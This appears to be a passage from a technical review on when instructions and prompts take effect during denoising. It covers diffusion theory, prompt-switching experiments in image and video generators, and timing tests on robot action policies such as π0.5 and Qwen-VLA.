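Physicists and mathematicians studied this kind of split before anyone applied it to robot instructions. In *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models*, Raya and Ambrogioni (2023) analysed a one-dimensional diffusion model with two equally likely data points, −1 and +1. While the noise is high, the process drifts towards the centre, and fluctuations to either side die away. Once the signal, as a fraction of its final size, passes √(√2 − 1) ≈ 0.64, the centre becomes unstable and each run falls towards one point or the other. If the time before the split contributes little, generation should be able to start late. They tested this on trained image generators and found that image quality stayed roughly constant as the start was delayed, up to a threshold, and then fell sharply.

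So in image generators, the very first steps may have no effect on the choice. This is compatible with the calculation above, because the choice happens at a certain noise level, and a sampler may take many steps or none above that level.

In *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024) call this split "speciation", by analogy with evolution. To measure when it happens, they stopped denoising an image at a given noise level, made two copies, finished denoising each with fresh random noise, and recorded how often both ended in the same class. As denoising proceeds, this rate rises from one half, when the class is still undecided, to one, when it is fixed. For data with one dominant direction separating two classes, they predicted that the timing depends on Λ, the variance of the data along that direction. The measured curves matched this prediction well on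 five image datasets.

For the straight path that flow matching uses, Biroli and Mézard (2026), in *Some remarks on the connection between generative diffusion and optimal transport*, work out when two equally likely clusters become distinguishable in the noisy data. If the clusters are narrow compared with the distance between them, this happens at

t ≈ m/(1 + m)

which is 0.75 for m = 3, 0.97 for m = 30 and 0.98 for m = 60. With 20 equal steps, step 0 runs from 1 to 0.95. It contains the decision level for the two longer vectors, while a policy with m = 3 does not reach its own until step 5. In the two-target example the average evidence at exactly this level is 2, and so is its spread.

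That balance is a general criterion. *The Entropic Signature of Class Speciation in Diffusion Models* (Handke, Stančević and colleagues, 2026) splits the log-odds between any two classes into a constant from their prior probabilities, an average amount of evidence and a fluctuation around that average. Following earlier work by Achilli and colleagues, it places the decision where the average and the fluctuation are of similar size. The paper also estimates how fast uncertainty about the class disappears in trained image generators. Most of it disappeared within a limited range of noise levels, which varied by class. "Tiger shark" emerged at higher noise than "paintbrush", presumably because coarse features are enough to recognise a tiger shark.

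In *Critical windows*, Li and Chen (2024) replaced this kind of physics argument with proofs. They take a finished sample, add noise up to some level, denoise it again and check whether a given feature has survived. For mixtures of compact clusters, they bound the noise levels at which the process has fixed one feature, such as the image showing a cat, but not another, such as the cat's colour. When time is measured so that the signal fades exponentially, the bounds depend on the logarithm of the distances between clusters. In terms of signal and noise, this matches the formula above, since clusters twice as far apart become distinguishable at about half the signal. In *Blink of an eye*, Li, Karan and Chen (2025) dropped the assumption about the clusters' shape and extended the theory to language models that generate one token at a time.

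Li and Chen also prove that nested clusters produce a sequence of decisions, with the widest separation first. For robots, this sharpens the idea that early steps choose the task and late steps refine the motion. An instruction pair that sends the arm to different cups changes most of the chunk and might have m = 3, with a decision level of 0.75. A pair that changes only how far the gripper closes at the end might have m = 0.5, which gives 0.33 by the same formula. The instruction determines both choices, but the second comes later because it changes the chunk less, not because it belongs to a separate refinement stage.

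### A prediction about models that also generate video

If the two targets differ by a similar amount in every value, m grows with the square root of the number of values. The choice should therefore be fixed at a higher noise level for larger outputs. Biroli and colleagues' data allow a fairly clean comparison between 2,000 images of pandas and seashores at 16 × 16 pixels and 2,000 at 32 × 32. The larger images have four times as many values, and Λ is also about four times as large, at 12.11 compared with 3.05. When we convert these results to the straight path by matching signal to noise, the predicted decision level rises from t = 0.59 for the smaller images to 0.77 for the larger ones.

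Bertrand, Gagneux and colleagues (2025) found a related trend in *On the Closed-Form of Flow Matching*, where they computed the exact velocity for real training images. At high noise, the velocity blends directions towards many images, and below some noise level it points at a single one. When they reduced photographs to several resolutions, this level was higher for the larger pictures. Their result is about when the velocity settles on one training image, which normally happens after it settles on a class, but the noise level depends on dimension for the same reason.

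A world action model that denoises future video and actions together should commit to a target at a higher noise level than a VLA that denoises only a small action chunk. If the network reads both the video and the actions, and their noise is independent, the evidence from the two adds, and so do their squared lengths. An action chunk with m = 3 joined to a video with m = 30 therefore behaves like a single output with m = √(3² + 30²) ≈ 30.1. The video then mostly determines the choice, and the actions follow it. Ji and colleagues found that most of the instruction's effect in Motus enters through the video during the first of 20 updates. This fits the prediction, although language has no direct route to Motus's actions in any case.

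The value of m depends on how much the two targets differ, not on their raw size. Padding and static background add nothing to it, so a large video in which only a small gripper differs may have a modest m. An experimenter can estimate m before running any swap by taking half the distance between the finished chunks (or videos) for the two instructions, averaged over starting noise. The fairest test would train the same policy with and without video denoising, or at two video resolutions, and compare the noise levels at which the effects of early and late swaps cross over. If the choice were fixed just as early without video denoising, the dimension argument would be wrong, or at least minor compared with other causes.

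Step numbers alone could mislead such a test. *Agentic World Action Models* (2026) describes a model trained on both video and actions with noise levels concentrated near pure noise by the formula t = 5u/(1 + 4u), where u is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 for the actions. A sampler that spaced 20 steps by the same formula would end step 0 at t = 0.99 instead of 0.95. In the worked swap with m = 30, the average evidence after step 0 would drop from 4.5 to 0.2, so the first step would no longer do much to fix the choice. The choice would still happen at about the same noise level, but several steps later.

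Coupling two outputs doesn't always make the decision happen earlier. *Dynamical Regimes of Multimodal Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that the strength of the coupling between two kinds of data shifts the decision time differently for what they share than for what distinguishes them. In one solvable case, the decision comes earliest at an intermediate coupling strength.

### Where real policies depart from the example

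Real targets are not points. People reach for the red cup in slightly different ways, so each target is a cloud of chunks. If the cloud has a spread of σ in every direction, the evidence becomes

2(1 − t)·⟨x, μ⟩ / ((1 − t)²σ² + t²)

and it no longer grows without limit as t falls. Its average levels off at 2m²/σ². With m = 3 and σ = 0.2 that is 450, and nothing changes in practice. With σ = 2 it is 4.5, with a spread of 3, so an instruction worth 2.94 still matters at the last step. Instruction pairs whose movements overlap heavily should therefore show no clear early decision.

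Unequal probabilities also change how the paths divide. With w = 0.5, one path splits evenly into two. According to *Mechanisms of speciation in generative Diffusion Models* (2026), when one target is favoured, the original path leads smoothly into it, and the other target appears as a separate branch at lower noise than in the even case. The formula m/(1 + m) assumes equal probabilities, so it is only a rough guide for a strong instruction.

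The network's output always contains some error, but this may have little effect on the timing. According to the survey *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026), a small error shifts the decision only through its component along the direction in which the paths separate. However, training may get that very component wrong. Klinger and colleagues found that a network trained only at noise levels well below the decision learns where the two clusters lie but not their relative weights, which it learns only from examples near the decision level. In the two-target example, the weight w represents the instruction, so a policy that saw few examples at the right noise level could learn both movements well and still respond poorly to the words. For large m, the relevant noise levels lie in a narrow range next to pure noise. Aranguri and Insulla (2024), in *Phase-aware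 Training Schedule Simplifies Learning in Flow-Based Generative Models*, note that the phase in which a network learns these probabilities vanishes as the dimension grows, unless the training schedule stretches it.

Small action chunks have a different problem. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) points out that the alternatives in robot data lie close together and overlap once noise is added, which pushes the network's output towards their average. In its experiments, an exact denoiser could still produce both alternatives in a limited number of steps, while an ordinary trained one often lost one of them, with many starting noises leading to the same few actions. For such a policy, the choice may be fixed before step 0, meaning that no starting noise leads to the other target. A swap test would then find little difference between the two unswapped runs, unless the instruction is strong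 enough to restore the lost alternative.

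## What prompt-timing experiments found in image and video generation

The idea that early denoising steps determine the broad result and late steps refine it comes from research on image generators. Accounts of that research often merge three separate findings: the layout of a picture appears early, the prompt has most of its effect early and is hardly needed later, and changing the prompt late cannot change what the picture shows.

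Each of these claims can be true without the others. The layout could come from the starting noise and depend little on the prompt. An early prompt could be enough when no later prompt contradicts it, but a later prompt that does could still override it. The experiments give good evidence that the layout forms early and that the prompt has an early effect, but they conflict on what a late prompt can do.

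### Layout appears early

In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) looked for signs of the image's layout in the internal activity of Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open image generator from 2022, during 50-step runs. They used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite another network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They labelled many of these features with object names such as "church" by checking where each feature was active in 40,000 generated images. Then, for 5,000 new prompts, they used the features from a single denoising step to predict which part of the picture the object named by each noun would occupy.

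At step 0, before the generator had altered the noise, the predicted regions already overlapped with the final ones, although the generator's provisional image showed nothing recognisable. The average overlap, measured as the area shared by both regions divided by the total area they cover, was about 0.26. This is modest, and some of it may come from ordinary composition, such as sky at the top and ground at the bottom. The predictions improved until about the middle of the run and then levelled off.

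Some of this early layout comes from the starting noise or from compositions the model learned in training, rather than from the prompt. At each step, Stable Diffusion's classifier-free guidance calls the model once with the prompt and once without it. Features from the call without the prompt also predicted the layout at step 0, though less accurately. The prompt could not have influenced those features, because it had not yet changed the image.

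Tinaz and colleagues also tried to move objects by editing the features. For ten kinds of object, including dogs, cars and phones, they strengthened the object's features in one quarter of the image and weakened them elsewhere. The object ended up in the chosen quarter 80 per cent of the time with edits in the early stage, 35 per cent in the middle stage and 23 per cent in the final stage. Chance would give 25 per cent. The strength setting also differed between stages, at 4,000 for the early stage, 400 for the middle and 1,000 for the final one, so timing may not explain the whole drop.

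In one of their middle-stage examples, they strengthened "book" in the top-left quarter of a picture mostly filled by a large book. The large book stayed where it was, but a tea cup in that quarter turned into a book. The content of a region may therefore still change after the picture's layout has settled.

The statistics of images plausibly explain this timing. *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* separates images into low frequencies (broad shapes) and high frequencies (edges and texture). Photographs are strongest at low frequencies, while random noise is about equally strong at all frequencies, so the broad shapes stand out first as the noise falls. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the maps of which pixels draw on which word already resembled the outlines of the final objects after about 10 of 50 steps. This matches the result for nested clusters, where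 the widest separation settles first.

### The prompt acts early

Balaji, Nah and colleagues (2022) argued early on, in *eDiff-I*, that generators use text mainly at high noise. They plotted the attention from image features to each word during a run. The words received a lot of attention at high noise, but at low noise most of the attention went to a null token, a placeholder that the network can attend to instead of the text. They concluded that one network was doing two rather different jobs, and trained separate networks for different ranges of noise.

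Attention maps show which inputs a network draws on, but not how much those inputs change the output. *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* measures this more directly by comparing the network's outputs with and without the prompt for the same noisy image. This amounts to local sensitivity with an empty prompt as the alternative. The difference between the outputs shrank as denoising went on.

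The same paper then removed the prompt partway through generation and ran the remaining steps without it. The test covered 30,000 captions, two samplers (DDIM with 50 steps and DPM-Solver with 25) and three generators. CLIP, a network trained to pair images with text, scored how well each finished image matched its caption. With Stable Diffusion 1.5 and DDIM, the score was 31.0 with the prompt present throughout and 16.7 without any prompt. With the prompt present for only the first 10 of the 50 steps, the score was 28.2, so those steps produced 80 per cent of the prompt's full effect. The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

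| Generator and sampler | Prompt in first 20% of steps | First 40% | First 60% | First 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, DDIM | 80% | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, DPM-Solver | 71% | 94% | 98% | 99% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, DDIM | 88% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| PixArt-Alpha, DDIM | 3% | 37% | 82% | 99% |
| PixArt-Alpha, DPM-Solver | 36% | 92% | 100% | 100% |

In both versions of Stable Diffusion, removing the prompt after 40 per cent of the steps caused little loss and cut computing time by more than a quarter. PixArt-Alpha, which uses a transformer instead of Stable Diffusion's convolutional network, needed the prompt for longer. With DDIM, the prompt had almost no effect when it was used for only ten of 50 steps.

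The two PixArt-Alpha rows differ only in the sampler, yet the first 20 per cent of steps gave 3 per cent of the effect with one sampler and 36 per cent with the other. The share of steps is therefore a poor guide to when the prompt matters, even within one model. DDIM also gave PixArt-Alpha poorer images with the full prompt, so part of the gap may come from how well that sampler suits the model.

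These results show that early text can be enough when the later steps receive no text. The paper only partly answers the harder question of whether early text prevails over different text supplied later. Stable Diffusion's text encoder reads a prompt from left to right and adds end-of-text tokens after the last word, so those tokens can carry a summary of the whole prompt. The researchers swapped the end-of-text tokens within each of 3,000 pairs of prompts. The images matched the prompt that supplied the end-of-text tokens (CLIP score 0.276) better than the prompt that supplied the words (0.236).

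They then used the donor's end-of-text tokens only for the first part of the run and restored the originals afterwards. As they shortened this part, the match with the donor's prompt declined only slightly until the replacement covered just the first few steps. This early swap worked even though the later text described a different picture. But the swap was incomplete because the receiver's ordinary words stayed in place throughout, so the text also conflicted during the early steps.

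In another test, the generator got the prompt only after a delay. As the delay grew to 20 of the 50 steps, the finished image quickly lost its resemblance to the one made with the prompt present throughout. This shows that the generator needs early text to produce the same image, but a late prompt for a blue bird might still produce a blue bird in a different pose and place.

### Late prompts have sometimes changed the content

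In *Attention Interpolation for Text-to-Image Diffusion*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) give the example that best fits the popular version of the idea. They started a 25-step generation with a prompt for a photo of a dog and switched to a prompt for a photo of a car, moving the switch one step later for each new image. After 5 steps with "dog", the remaining 20 steps with "car" could no longer turn the picture into a car. The result of this late swap is clear, but the evidence is a single row of images for one pair of prompts.

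He and colleagues also report a result that suggests how the dog could remain after the prompt changes. In 100 trials, they replaced parts of one image's attention with those of another. Replacing self-attention, through which regions of the image draw on each other, reproduced the other image's layout almost exactly, but replacing cross-attention, through which the image draws on the text, did not. They did not vary the timing of the replacements, so the trials do not show at which step an image's content is decided. The results are consistent with the idea that once a rough dog exists, later steps preserve it by drawing on the image itself.

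Balaji and colleagues had found something quite different two years earlier. They also switched prompts partway through, and compared images in which the second prompt covered different shares of the run. When it covered only the last 7 per cent of the steps, it had no visible effect. When it covered the last 30 per cent, the picture showed traces of both prompts, with a lion in place of the first prompt's lemur and honey in place of its playing cards. When it covered the last 60 per cent, it took over completely. (The caption describes these percentages as the share of steps before the switch, but its account of the images only makes sense if they are the share after it.)

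In one generator, a new prompt failed after 20 per cent of the steps, while in another it could still replace the main objects after 70 per cent. Both experiments support a point of no return, but its timing differed widely between them.

Part of the disagreement may come from how each sampler spaces its steps. Stable Diffusion's usual schedule reaches a noise level of about t = 0.83 a fifth of the way through the run, 0.69 at two fifths and 0.54 at three fifths, where t is the point on the straight path with the same signal-to-noise ratio. *eDiff-I* defines noise differently, so 70 per cent of its steps need not correspond to the same noise level as 70 per cent of Stable Diffusion's.

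The choice of prompts probably matters too. Turning a dog into a car changes the outline of the main object, while a lion can fill much of the same area of the picture as a lemur. The reasoning in the two-target example suggests that the lemur-to-lion change should remain possible later in denoising. Neither paper tested this by comparing switches between similar objects with switches between dissimilar ones in the same generator, though such an experiment would need little compute.

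In *Localizing Object-level Shape Variations with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Patashnik, Garibi and colleagues (2023) divided denoising into three intervals and changed one word of the prompt between intervals. If they replaced "balls" with "pyramids" in "Two balls on the street" after the first interval, for example, the finished picture showed pyramids but kept the layout and background of the picture of balls. When they changed the word again for the third interval, the pyramids kept their shape and took on the texture of whatever the new word named. They concluded that the first interval controls layout, the second the shape of objects and the third fine detail.

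If this is right, the usual claim that early steps determine "the content" is too imprecise, because the word in the second interval still determined what the two objects were after the first interval had set their positions.

But the swap itself may have helped preserve the layout. In cross-attention, keys determine which parts of the image respond to which word, and values determine what the word contributes there. Patashnik and colleagues computed the values from the new prompt but kept the original prompt's keys, which they say help control where each word takes effect. The later steps therefore still used some placement information from the first prompt, and changing the prompt completely might have disturbed the layout more. The evidence for the three intervals also consists of example images, without a count of how often each pattern occurred.

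All three prompt-switching results thus rest on pictures chosen for display. None of the papers reports the proportion of runs that changed from one object to the other at each switch point, which a robot experiment would need to report. The claim that a late prompt cannot change the content is the weakest of the three, and *eDiff-I* and Patashnik and colleagues both give counterexamples. The examples consistently show that changing the prompt in the very last steps has little effect on which objects appear.

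### Style and texture respond later

Some properties of an image are easier to change in the middle of a run than at the start. Besides moving objects, Tinaz and colleagues edited features connected with a cartoon look, with sea and sand, and with paintings, applying these edits across the whole image. They tried each edit on 1,000 prompts and counted it as successful if it raised the image's CLIP similarity to the intended concept. They also measured how much the image changed overall with LPIPS, a standard score of perceptual difference.

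| Stage of the edit | Success rate | Average gain in similarity | Overall change to the image (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 69% | 0.007 | 0.653 |
| Middle | 93% | 0.021 | 0.385 |
| Final | 78% | 0.006 | 0.114 |

Early edits changed the picture a lot, but they mostly rearranged it and did not apply the requested style. Middle-stage edits changed the style and left objects in place. Final-stage edits changed the texture only slightly.

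The success rates understate how much the effects differ. Any rise in similarity counts as a success, however small, so an edit unrelated to the style might succeed about half the time. The average gain is more informative, and it was about three times as large in the middle of denoising as at either end. Because the edits acted on internal features, they show when the image's style can be changed, which may differ from when words about style have their effect.

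The most recent experiment of this kind directly changed an image instruction rather than a text prompt. In *Disentangled Stylized Image Generation via IP-Cross-Attention Rearrangement*, Dong, Lyu and colleagues (November 2026) gave Stable Diffusion 1.5 a reference picture through IP-Adapter, an add-on that feeds image features into the generator alongside the text. They supplied the picture during only part of the process, which they count as 1,000 steps from the start of generation. When supplied in the first 300 steps, the picture mainly affected layout and colour. In the middle steps, it contributed content and style, but the layout no longer followed the reference. In the last 300, it added texture and fine detail.

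To back up the examples, they paired style pictures with text prompts and scored how well each result matched the text and how closely it resembled the style picture. The influence on style was again greatest in the middle of denoising. This supports the middle-stage findings of Tinaz and colleagues by a different method, although both teams used closely related versions of Stable Diffusion.

In this experiment, colour is set near the start of the process and texture near the end. The frequency argument could explain this, because a broad patch of colour is a low-frequency property, like layout, whereas texture depends on high frequencies. "Red" may therefore act earlier than "woollen", so it would be a mistake to assign every adjective to the late steps.

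In the end-of-text experiment, when the words came from one prompt and the end-of-text tokens from another, the object usually followed the tokens, but the colour sometimes followed the words. The researchers suggest that a colour can fit whatever shape has formed, while a second object's name conflicts with that shape. These results show which properties can combine, but not when the colour took effect, because the mixed prompt was present throughout generation.

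Nearly all of these image studies, including the one from November 2026, use versions of Stable Diffusion from 2022. The main exception is PixArt-Alpha, where the text mattered for longer, so the exact percentages may not hold for other image models.

### Video models settle on a route early

Maze solving with video generators is the closest of these experiments to robot control, because the important part of the output is a path. In *Video Models Reason Early*, Newman, Zhu and Russakovsky (2026) gave two video generators a picture of a maze and a prompt to animate an elf walking to a gift while avoiding frozen lakes. The picture fixed the positions of the lakes and the gift, so the main thing left to generate was the elf's route.

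To see the route before the video was finished, they used the network's current estimate of the final result. In flow matching this is

x̂ = x_t − t·v(x_t, t)

where x_t is the noisy video. They decoded the estimate into frames after various numbers of denoising steps. For every cell of the maze, they counted the pixels that differed from the background, added up over all the frames. The counts form a map of where movement took place. Finally, they compared the map from each step with the map from the finished video by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the movement has the same distribution over the cells and 0 when the two maps have no moving cells in common.

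For Wan2.2-14B, the average similarity over 163 mazes of 4 × 4 cells was 0.93 at step 5 of 40 and nearly 1 by step 10. Videos from different starting noise had a diversity of 68 per cent on a similar scale, or a similarity of only about 0.32, so the score at step 5 is much higher than the overlap expected between any two routes through a small maze. After step 5, denoising mostly sharpened the picture and seldom changed the path. However, the measure adds up all the frames, so it would miss a change in the order or speed of the elf's movements.

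The other generator, HunyuanVideo-1.5, takes eight denoising steps. Newman and colleagues found that both models settled on a route within the first 10 to 15 per cent of their steps, which is roughly the first step for HunyuanVideo.

Measured by noise level, the route was set even earlier than these fractions suggest. The sampler for Wan2.2 used a shift setting of 5, which normally concentrates the steps near pure noise by the same formula as in *Agentic World Action Models*. After 5 of the 40 steps, t is still 0.97, and after 10 it is 0.94. The route was mostly visible while the video was still nearly all noise, as the two-target calculation would suggest for a large output.

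A second experiment tested whether the route could still change during denoising. Newman and colleagues took the estimated video at some step, added noise again and let the model finish. The new route differed from the old one by at most 25 per cent, compared with 68 per cent between routes from different starting noises. Routes varied more when noise was added earlier or the maze was larger, but even those re-noised after the first step were much more alike than routes from separate starts. The researchers take this as a sign that the initial noise largely determines the route.

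The early estimates also predicted success. The team built a search method that denoised many videos for a few steps, scored the visible routes and finished only the most promising ones. On the 4 × 4 mazes, the two best-scoring candidates gave a success rate of 90.7 per cent, compared with 40.7 per cent for random picks. Scoring the routes after only 2 steps worked less well, because the estimate did not yet contain enough of the route. For larger mazes, waiting for 10 or 15 steps worked better, which suggests that longer or more complicated routes take more steps to settle.

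This is strong evidence that a motion plan can form early, but it doesn't show that the prompt acts early, because the researchers never changed or removed the prompt during a run. The variety came from the starting noise, since the prompt was the same in every run.

In some of the failures, the early plan contradicted the prompt. In four "decoy" mazes, the gift was next to the elf but a lake blocked the direct way, so the elf had to take a detour of four or five moves. Only 6 per cent of the generated videos solved these mazes, and in more than half of the failures the elf walked into the lake despite the prompt's instruction to avoid it. To test the effect of the words directly, one could put a red gift and a blue gift in the same maze, switch the colour named in the prompt at different steps, and record which gift the elf reaches.

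## Whether the image finding should carry over to robot actions

Robot policies and image generators denoise in much the same way, so one might expect early steps to choose a robot's task just as they set a picture's layout. But a chunk of motor commands is a very different thing from a picture. The analogy depends on an argument with four parts:

1. Denoising settles the coarse part of its output before the fine part.
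2. The coarse part of an action chunk is the overall path of the arm.
3. The path reveals which task or object the robot has chosen.
4. Language that picks the task must therefore act early, while the path is forming.

### The frequency argument for a reach

Take just one number from each of the 50 commands in a chunk, the gripper's sideways position. A reach starts slowly, speeds up and slows down again at the target. A simple curve of this shape, covering a distance A, is

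position at command n = (A/2)·(1 − cos(π(n + ½)/50)), for n = 0 to 49

Any list of 50 numbers is a sum of 50 cosine waves, ranging from a constant to the fastest possible oscillation. This reach needs only the constant and the slowest wave. On a scale where random noise has a strength of about 1 in every wave, the constant has a strength of 3.5A and the slowest wave has a strength of 2.5A.

At noise level t, a wave of full strength c has strength (1 − t)·c and the noise has strength t, so the wave emerges from the noise at t = c/(1 + c), where the two are equal. If A is 1, the two waves of the reach emerge at t = 0.78 and t = 0.71. A fast wiggle of size 0.05 has c = 0.25 and emerges only at t = 0.2. In a ten-step run, the noisy chunk therefore shows the reach by about step 3 and the wiggle by about step 8, much as a noisy photograph shows broad shapes before fine detail.

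The argument is weaker for policies that output the change from one command to the next instead of a position. Taking differences strengthens fast variations relative to slow ones, which narrows the gap in strength between the coarse and fine parts of the motion.

*Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report* (2026), on a 4-billion-parameter VLA from X Square Robot, applies this reasoning to robots. The team thinks the case is stronger for actions than for images, because fine detail in a photograph carries meaning, whereas what matters in a robot's movement is mostly the smooth trend. They hypothesise that high noise levels determine the global shape of a trajectory and that low noise levels mainly refine what is left.

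They changed the training loss accordingly. The network still outputs a velocity, but the loss measures the error in the finished chunk that this velocity implies, x_t − t·v. An error in v is multiplied by t in that chunk, so the new loss equals the ordinary one multiplied by t². Their training already drew high noise levels more often, and the t² factor raises the noisier half of the range from 65 per cent of the total weight to about 91 per cent.

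On the simulated LIBERO tasks, with everything else the same, the new loss reached a peak success rate of 96.5 per cent. The ordinary loss was slightly ahead at 10,000 training steps, but it peaked 6.2 points lower and did not catch up with longer training.

This result is useful for training but supports the hypothesis only indirectly. The ordinary loss magnifies an error in the implied chunk by 1/t², a factor of 100 at t = 0.1. The new loss may have helped simply by removing that magnification, whether or not high noise levels determine the shape of the path. The comparison also did not vary the instruction, so it does not show at which denoising steps the instruction affects the actions.

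### How actions change during a run

A more direct test is to watch the action chunk form. In *Toward Real-Time VLAs*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026) recorded the velocities of π0.5 in six ten-step runs on different observations, with the same instruction and starting noise. The velocity's size and direction changed little through the early and middle steps. Near the end, its size changed more in most runs, and its direction changed more sharply at the last step in all six.

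A constant velocity means that the network's implied finished chunk is not changing, so on these observations the first call had already produced most of the action. That is earlier than the frequency argument requires, presumably because the network also receives the camera images and the instruction and can use them to predict the path before it emerges from the noise.

The turn at the end may be a small correction, even though it looks like a burst of activity. At t = 0.1, any revision of the implied chunk changes the velocity by ten times as much.

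Wu and colleagues used this pattern to build a sampler with two steps. The first goes from t = 1 to t = 0.3 and produces a coarse action. The second goes from t = 0.3 to t = 0 and refines it. After they retrained the policy for this schedule, the model's computing time fell from 61.6 to 22.0 milliseconds per chunk, and errors on two recorded sequences stayed about the same.

On a real robot folding T-shirts, the two-step sampler succeeded in 26 of 30 attempts with one method of joining successive chunks, down from 29, and in 21 with another method, down from 23. Thirty attempts are too few to tell whether the sampler causes a loss of this size. Either way, one long step can evidently do most of the denoising needed to generate an action. However, the 0.7 is a design choice, not a measurement of where coarse generation ends.

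A different experiment suggests that late steps can do more than refine the action. *RoboPrompt* (Zou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which a person steers a robot by drawing a path or a target point on the camera image, or by giving a rough direction. A small separate model turns this guidance into a draft chunk. The program adds noise to the draft up to a chosen level t, and the robot's own policy denoises it from there. At t = 0 the result is the draft, and at t = 1 it is what the policy would have done without guidance.

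Zou and colleagues found that denoising steps contribute unequally in both flow-matching and classic diffusion policies. A small number of steps changed the draft action substantially, and starting from higher noise levels made little further difference. If every step contributed equally, the result would have moved steadily from the draft towards the policy's own action as the starting noise level rose.

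A lightly noised draft goes through only the last few steps, so those steps can evidently change an action a lot. This doesn't necessarily contradict Wu and colleagues. A human-guided draft may be unlike anything the policy would produce, which leaves the late steps a lot to correct. In an ordinary run, the late steps receive a chunk that the same policy has been shaping since step 0. Coarse-to-fine generation is therefore a better description of a typical run than of what the late steps can do.

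### When the path does not reveal the object

Zou and colleagues' steering test also bears on the third part of the argument. They trained policies to put bread in a pot, a left toaster or a right toaster, with 46 demonstrations for each target. The wording was the same for all three, so only the guidance indicated which target to choose. Across three policies, the arm moved as directed in 97 to 100 per cent of interventions. People intervened between two and five times per attempt on average, so one intervention was often not enough to finish the task.

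When targets are as far apart as these, the path largely reveals which one the robot is reaching for, but it may not when they are close together. Suppose one noise unit corresponds to 20 centimetres of sideways movement, and the robot can reach for either of two objects that are equally likely under the policy. Half the difference between the two chunks is a slow reaching curve, whose length m shrinks as the objects get closer together. The table shows the noise level at which the two chunks become distinguishable, using the formula m/(1 + m) from the two-target calculation.

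| What differs between the two instructions | m | Noise level | First step at or below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects 40 cm apart | 4.3 | 0.81 | 2 |
| Cups 8 cm apart | 0.87 | 0.46 | 6 |
| Pens 2 cm apart | 0.22 | 0.18 | 9 |
| Gripper closes or stays open for the last five commands | 2.2 | 0.69 | 4 |
| Nothing within this chunk | 0 | none | none |

The exact levels are illustrative, since real commands contain other numbers that also differ, which would raise m. But the first three rows show a weakness in the argument. The difference between the two reaches has the same low frequency in all three, yet the step at which it emerges ranges from 2 to 9 because it depends on the size of the difference in noise units. When two pens lie side by side, the arm travels to the same part of the table for either, and the choice between them is a small adjustment to a shared path. This adjustment would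 usually be described as a late refinement, even though the task depends on it.

The gripper row shows the opposite. Closing the gripper is a sudden change at the end of the chunk, and less than a third of its strength (measured as squared length) lies in the two slow waves that make up a reach. It still emerges fairly early, because policies rescale each number separately. *Qwen-VLA* (2026), for example, rescales each number so that nearly its whole range in the data runs from −1 to 1. A gripper opening of a few centimetres then counts as much as the arm's widest swing. So although "close the gripper" affects a late part of the movement, it doesn't necessarily take effect late in denoising.

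A word such as "gently" is more likely to affect the robot's actions late in denoising. If it makes the arm cover 16 centimetres in a second instead of 20, m is about 0.43, and the difference emerges at t = 0.30. If it changes only the speed of the last few centimetres, m is even smaller.

The case in the last row is probably common. A chunk often lasts about a second, and an arm that first has to rise out of a box may move the same way for both cups in that time. The instruction then has no visible effect at any denoising step. The movements differ only in a later chunk, which the policy computes from a new camera image. An experimenter who tests only the first chunk of each task could wrongly conclude that the policy ignores language.

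The path can also include details that the instruction leaves out. The Qwen team notes that a label such as "pick up the ceramic bowl" fits very different movements, including a grasp from the left or from the right. The early steps have to determine which movement the arm makes, and because the label doesn't specify one, the result may depend on the starting noise. More detailed wording can determine the movement instead. The team therefore had about 48,000 videos captioned in detail, with instructions such as rotating the bowl clockwise for two full circles. Words like "clockwise" describe how to do a task, not which object to use, but they change the whole path and so should have their effect early. The early steps therefore determine the path, which is the same as determining the task only when different tasks require clearly different paths.

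### What training at different noise levels shows

Even when the path identifies the object, the fourth part of the argument does not quite follow. Something has to determine the path while it forms, but that could be the scene or the starting noise rather than the instruction. If the instruction did determine it, a later instruction might still override the first, as can happen in the two-target calculation.

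The Qwen team has relevant evidence from training. Before showing their model any images, they trained its action expert to produce movements from text alone. In this stage, they drew noise levels either from a distribution that favours middle levels or from a Beta distribution, the common choice for VLAs. They then fine-tuned each version with images and measured its success on Simpler-WidowX, a set of simulated tasks.

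The best result, 71.1 per cent, came from using middle levels in the text-only stage and the Beta distribution in fine-tuning. Using middle levels in both stages gave 62.8 per cent, and skipping the text-only stage gave 60.9. *Qwen-VLA* gives two figures for Beta in both stages, 65.4 and 59.4 per cent, both well below 71.1. One of them probably belongs to the remaining combination, Beta in the text-only stage and middle levels in fine-tuning.

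The team's explanation is that, when there is no image to help, middle noise levels best teach the link between language and action. That may be right, but it's unclear whether the middle levels were compared with lower or higher noise. The team describes its Beta distribution as favouring nearly clean chunks, whereas the Beta distributions of Black and colleagues and of *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report* favour noisy ones. If the team's distribution did favour clean chunks, the result fits the idea that language matters more at higher noise, but if it favoured pure noise, the result suggests that language matters more at lower noise.

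A network may learn most about words at one noise level but be most influenced by them at another when it runs, as the two-target example shows. Suppose the instruction completely determines the target and m is 1. A network that ignores the instruction has to work out the target from the noisy chunk. For each loss, the table gives the average squared error that this network could remove by learning the words.

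| Noise level | Ordinary velocity loss | Loss on the implied finished chunk |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.6 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.03 |

At pure noise, the chunk contains no information about the target, so the network's guess without the instruction is least accurate. At t = 0.6 the guess is somewhat better, but the velocity magnifies the remaining error, so using the instruction reduces the loss more than it does at pure noise. By t = 0.3, the chunk alone is usually enough to identify the target. With the ordinary loss, the incentive to learn the instructions is therefore strongest in the middle of the range. However, once this network has learned them perfectly, the last instruction it receives determines the target.

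A real network uses the same weights at every noise level, so what it learns about "red" at t = 0.5 can change its output at t = 1. An experiment on training can therefore help in designing a better policy, but finding out when the instruction acts requires changing the instruction during a denoising run.

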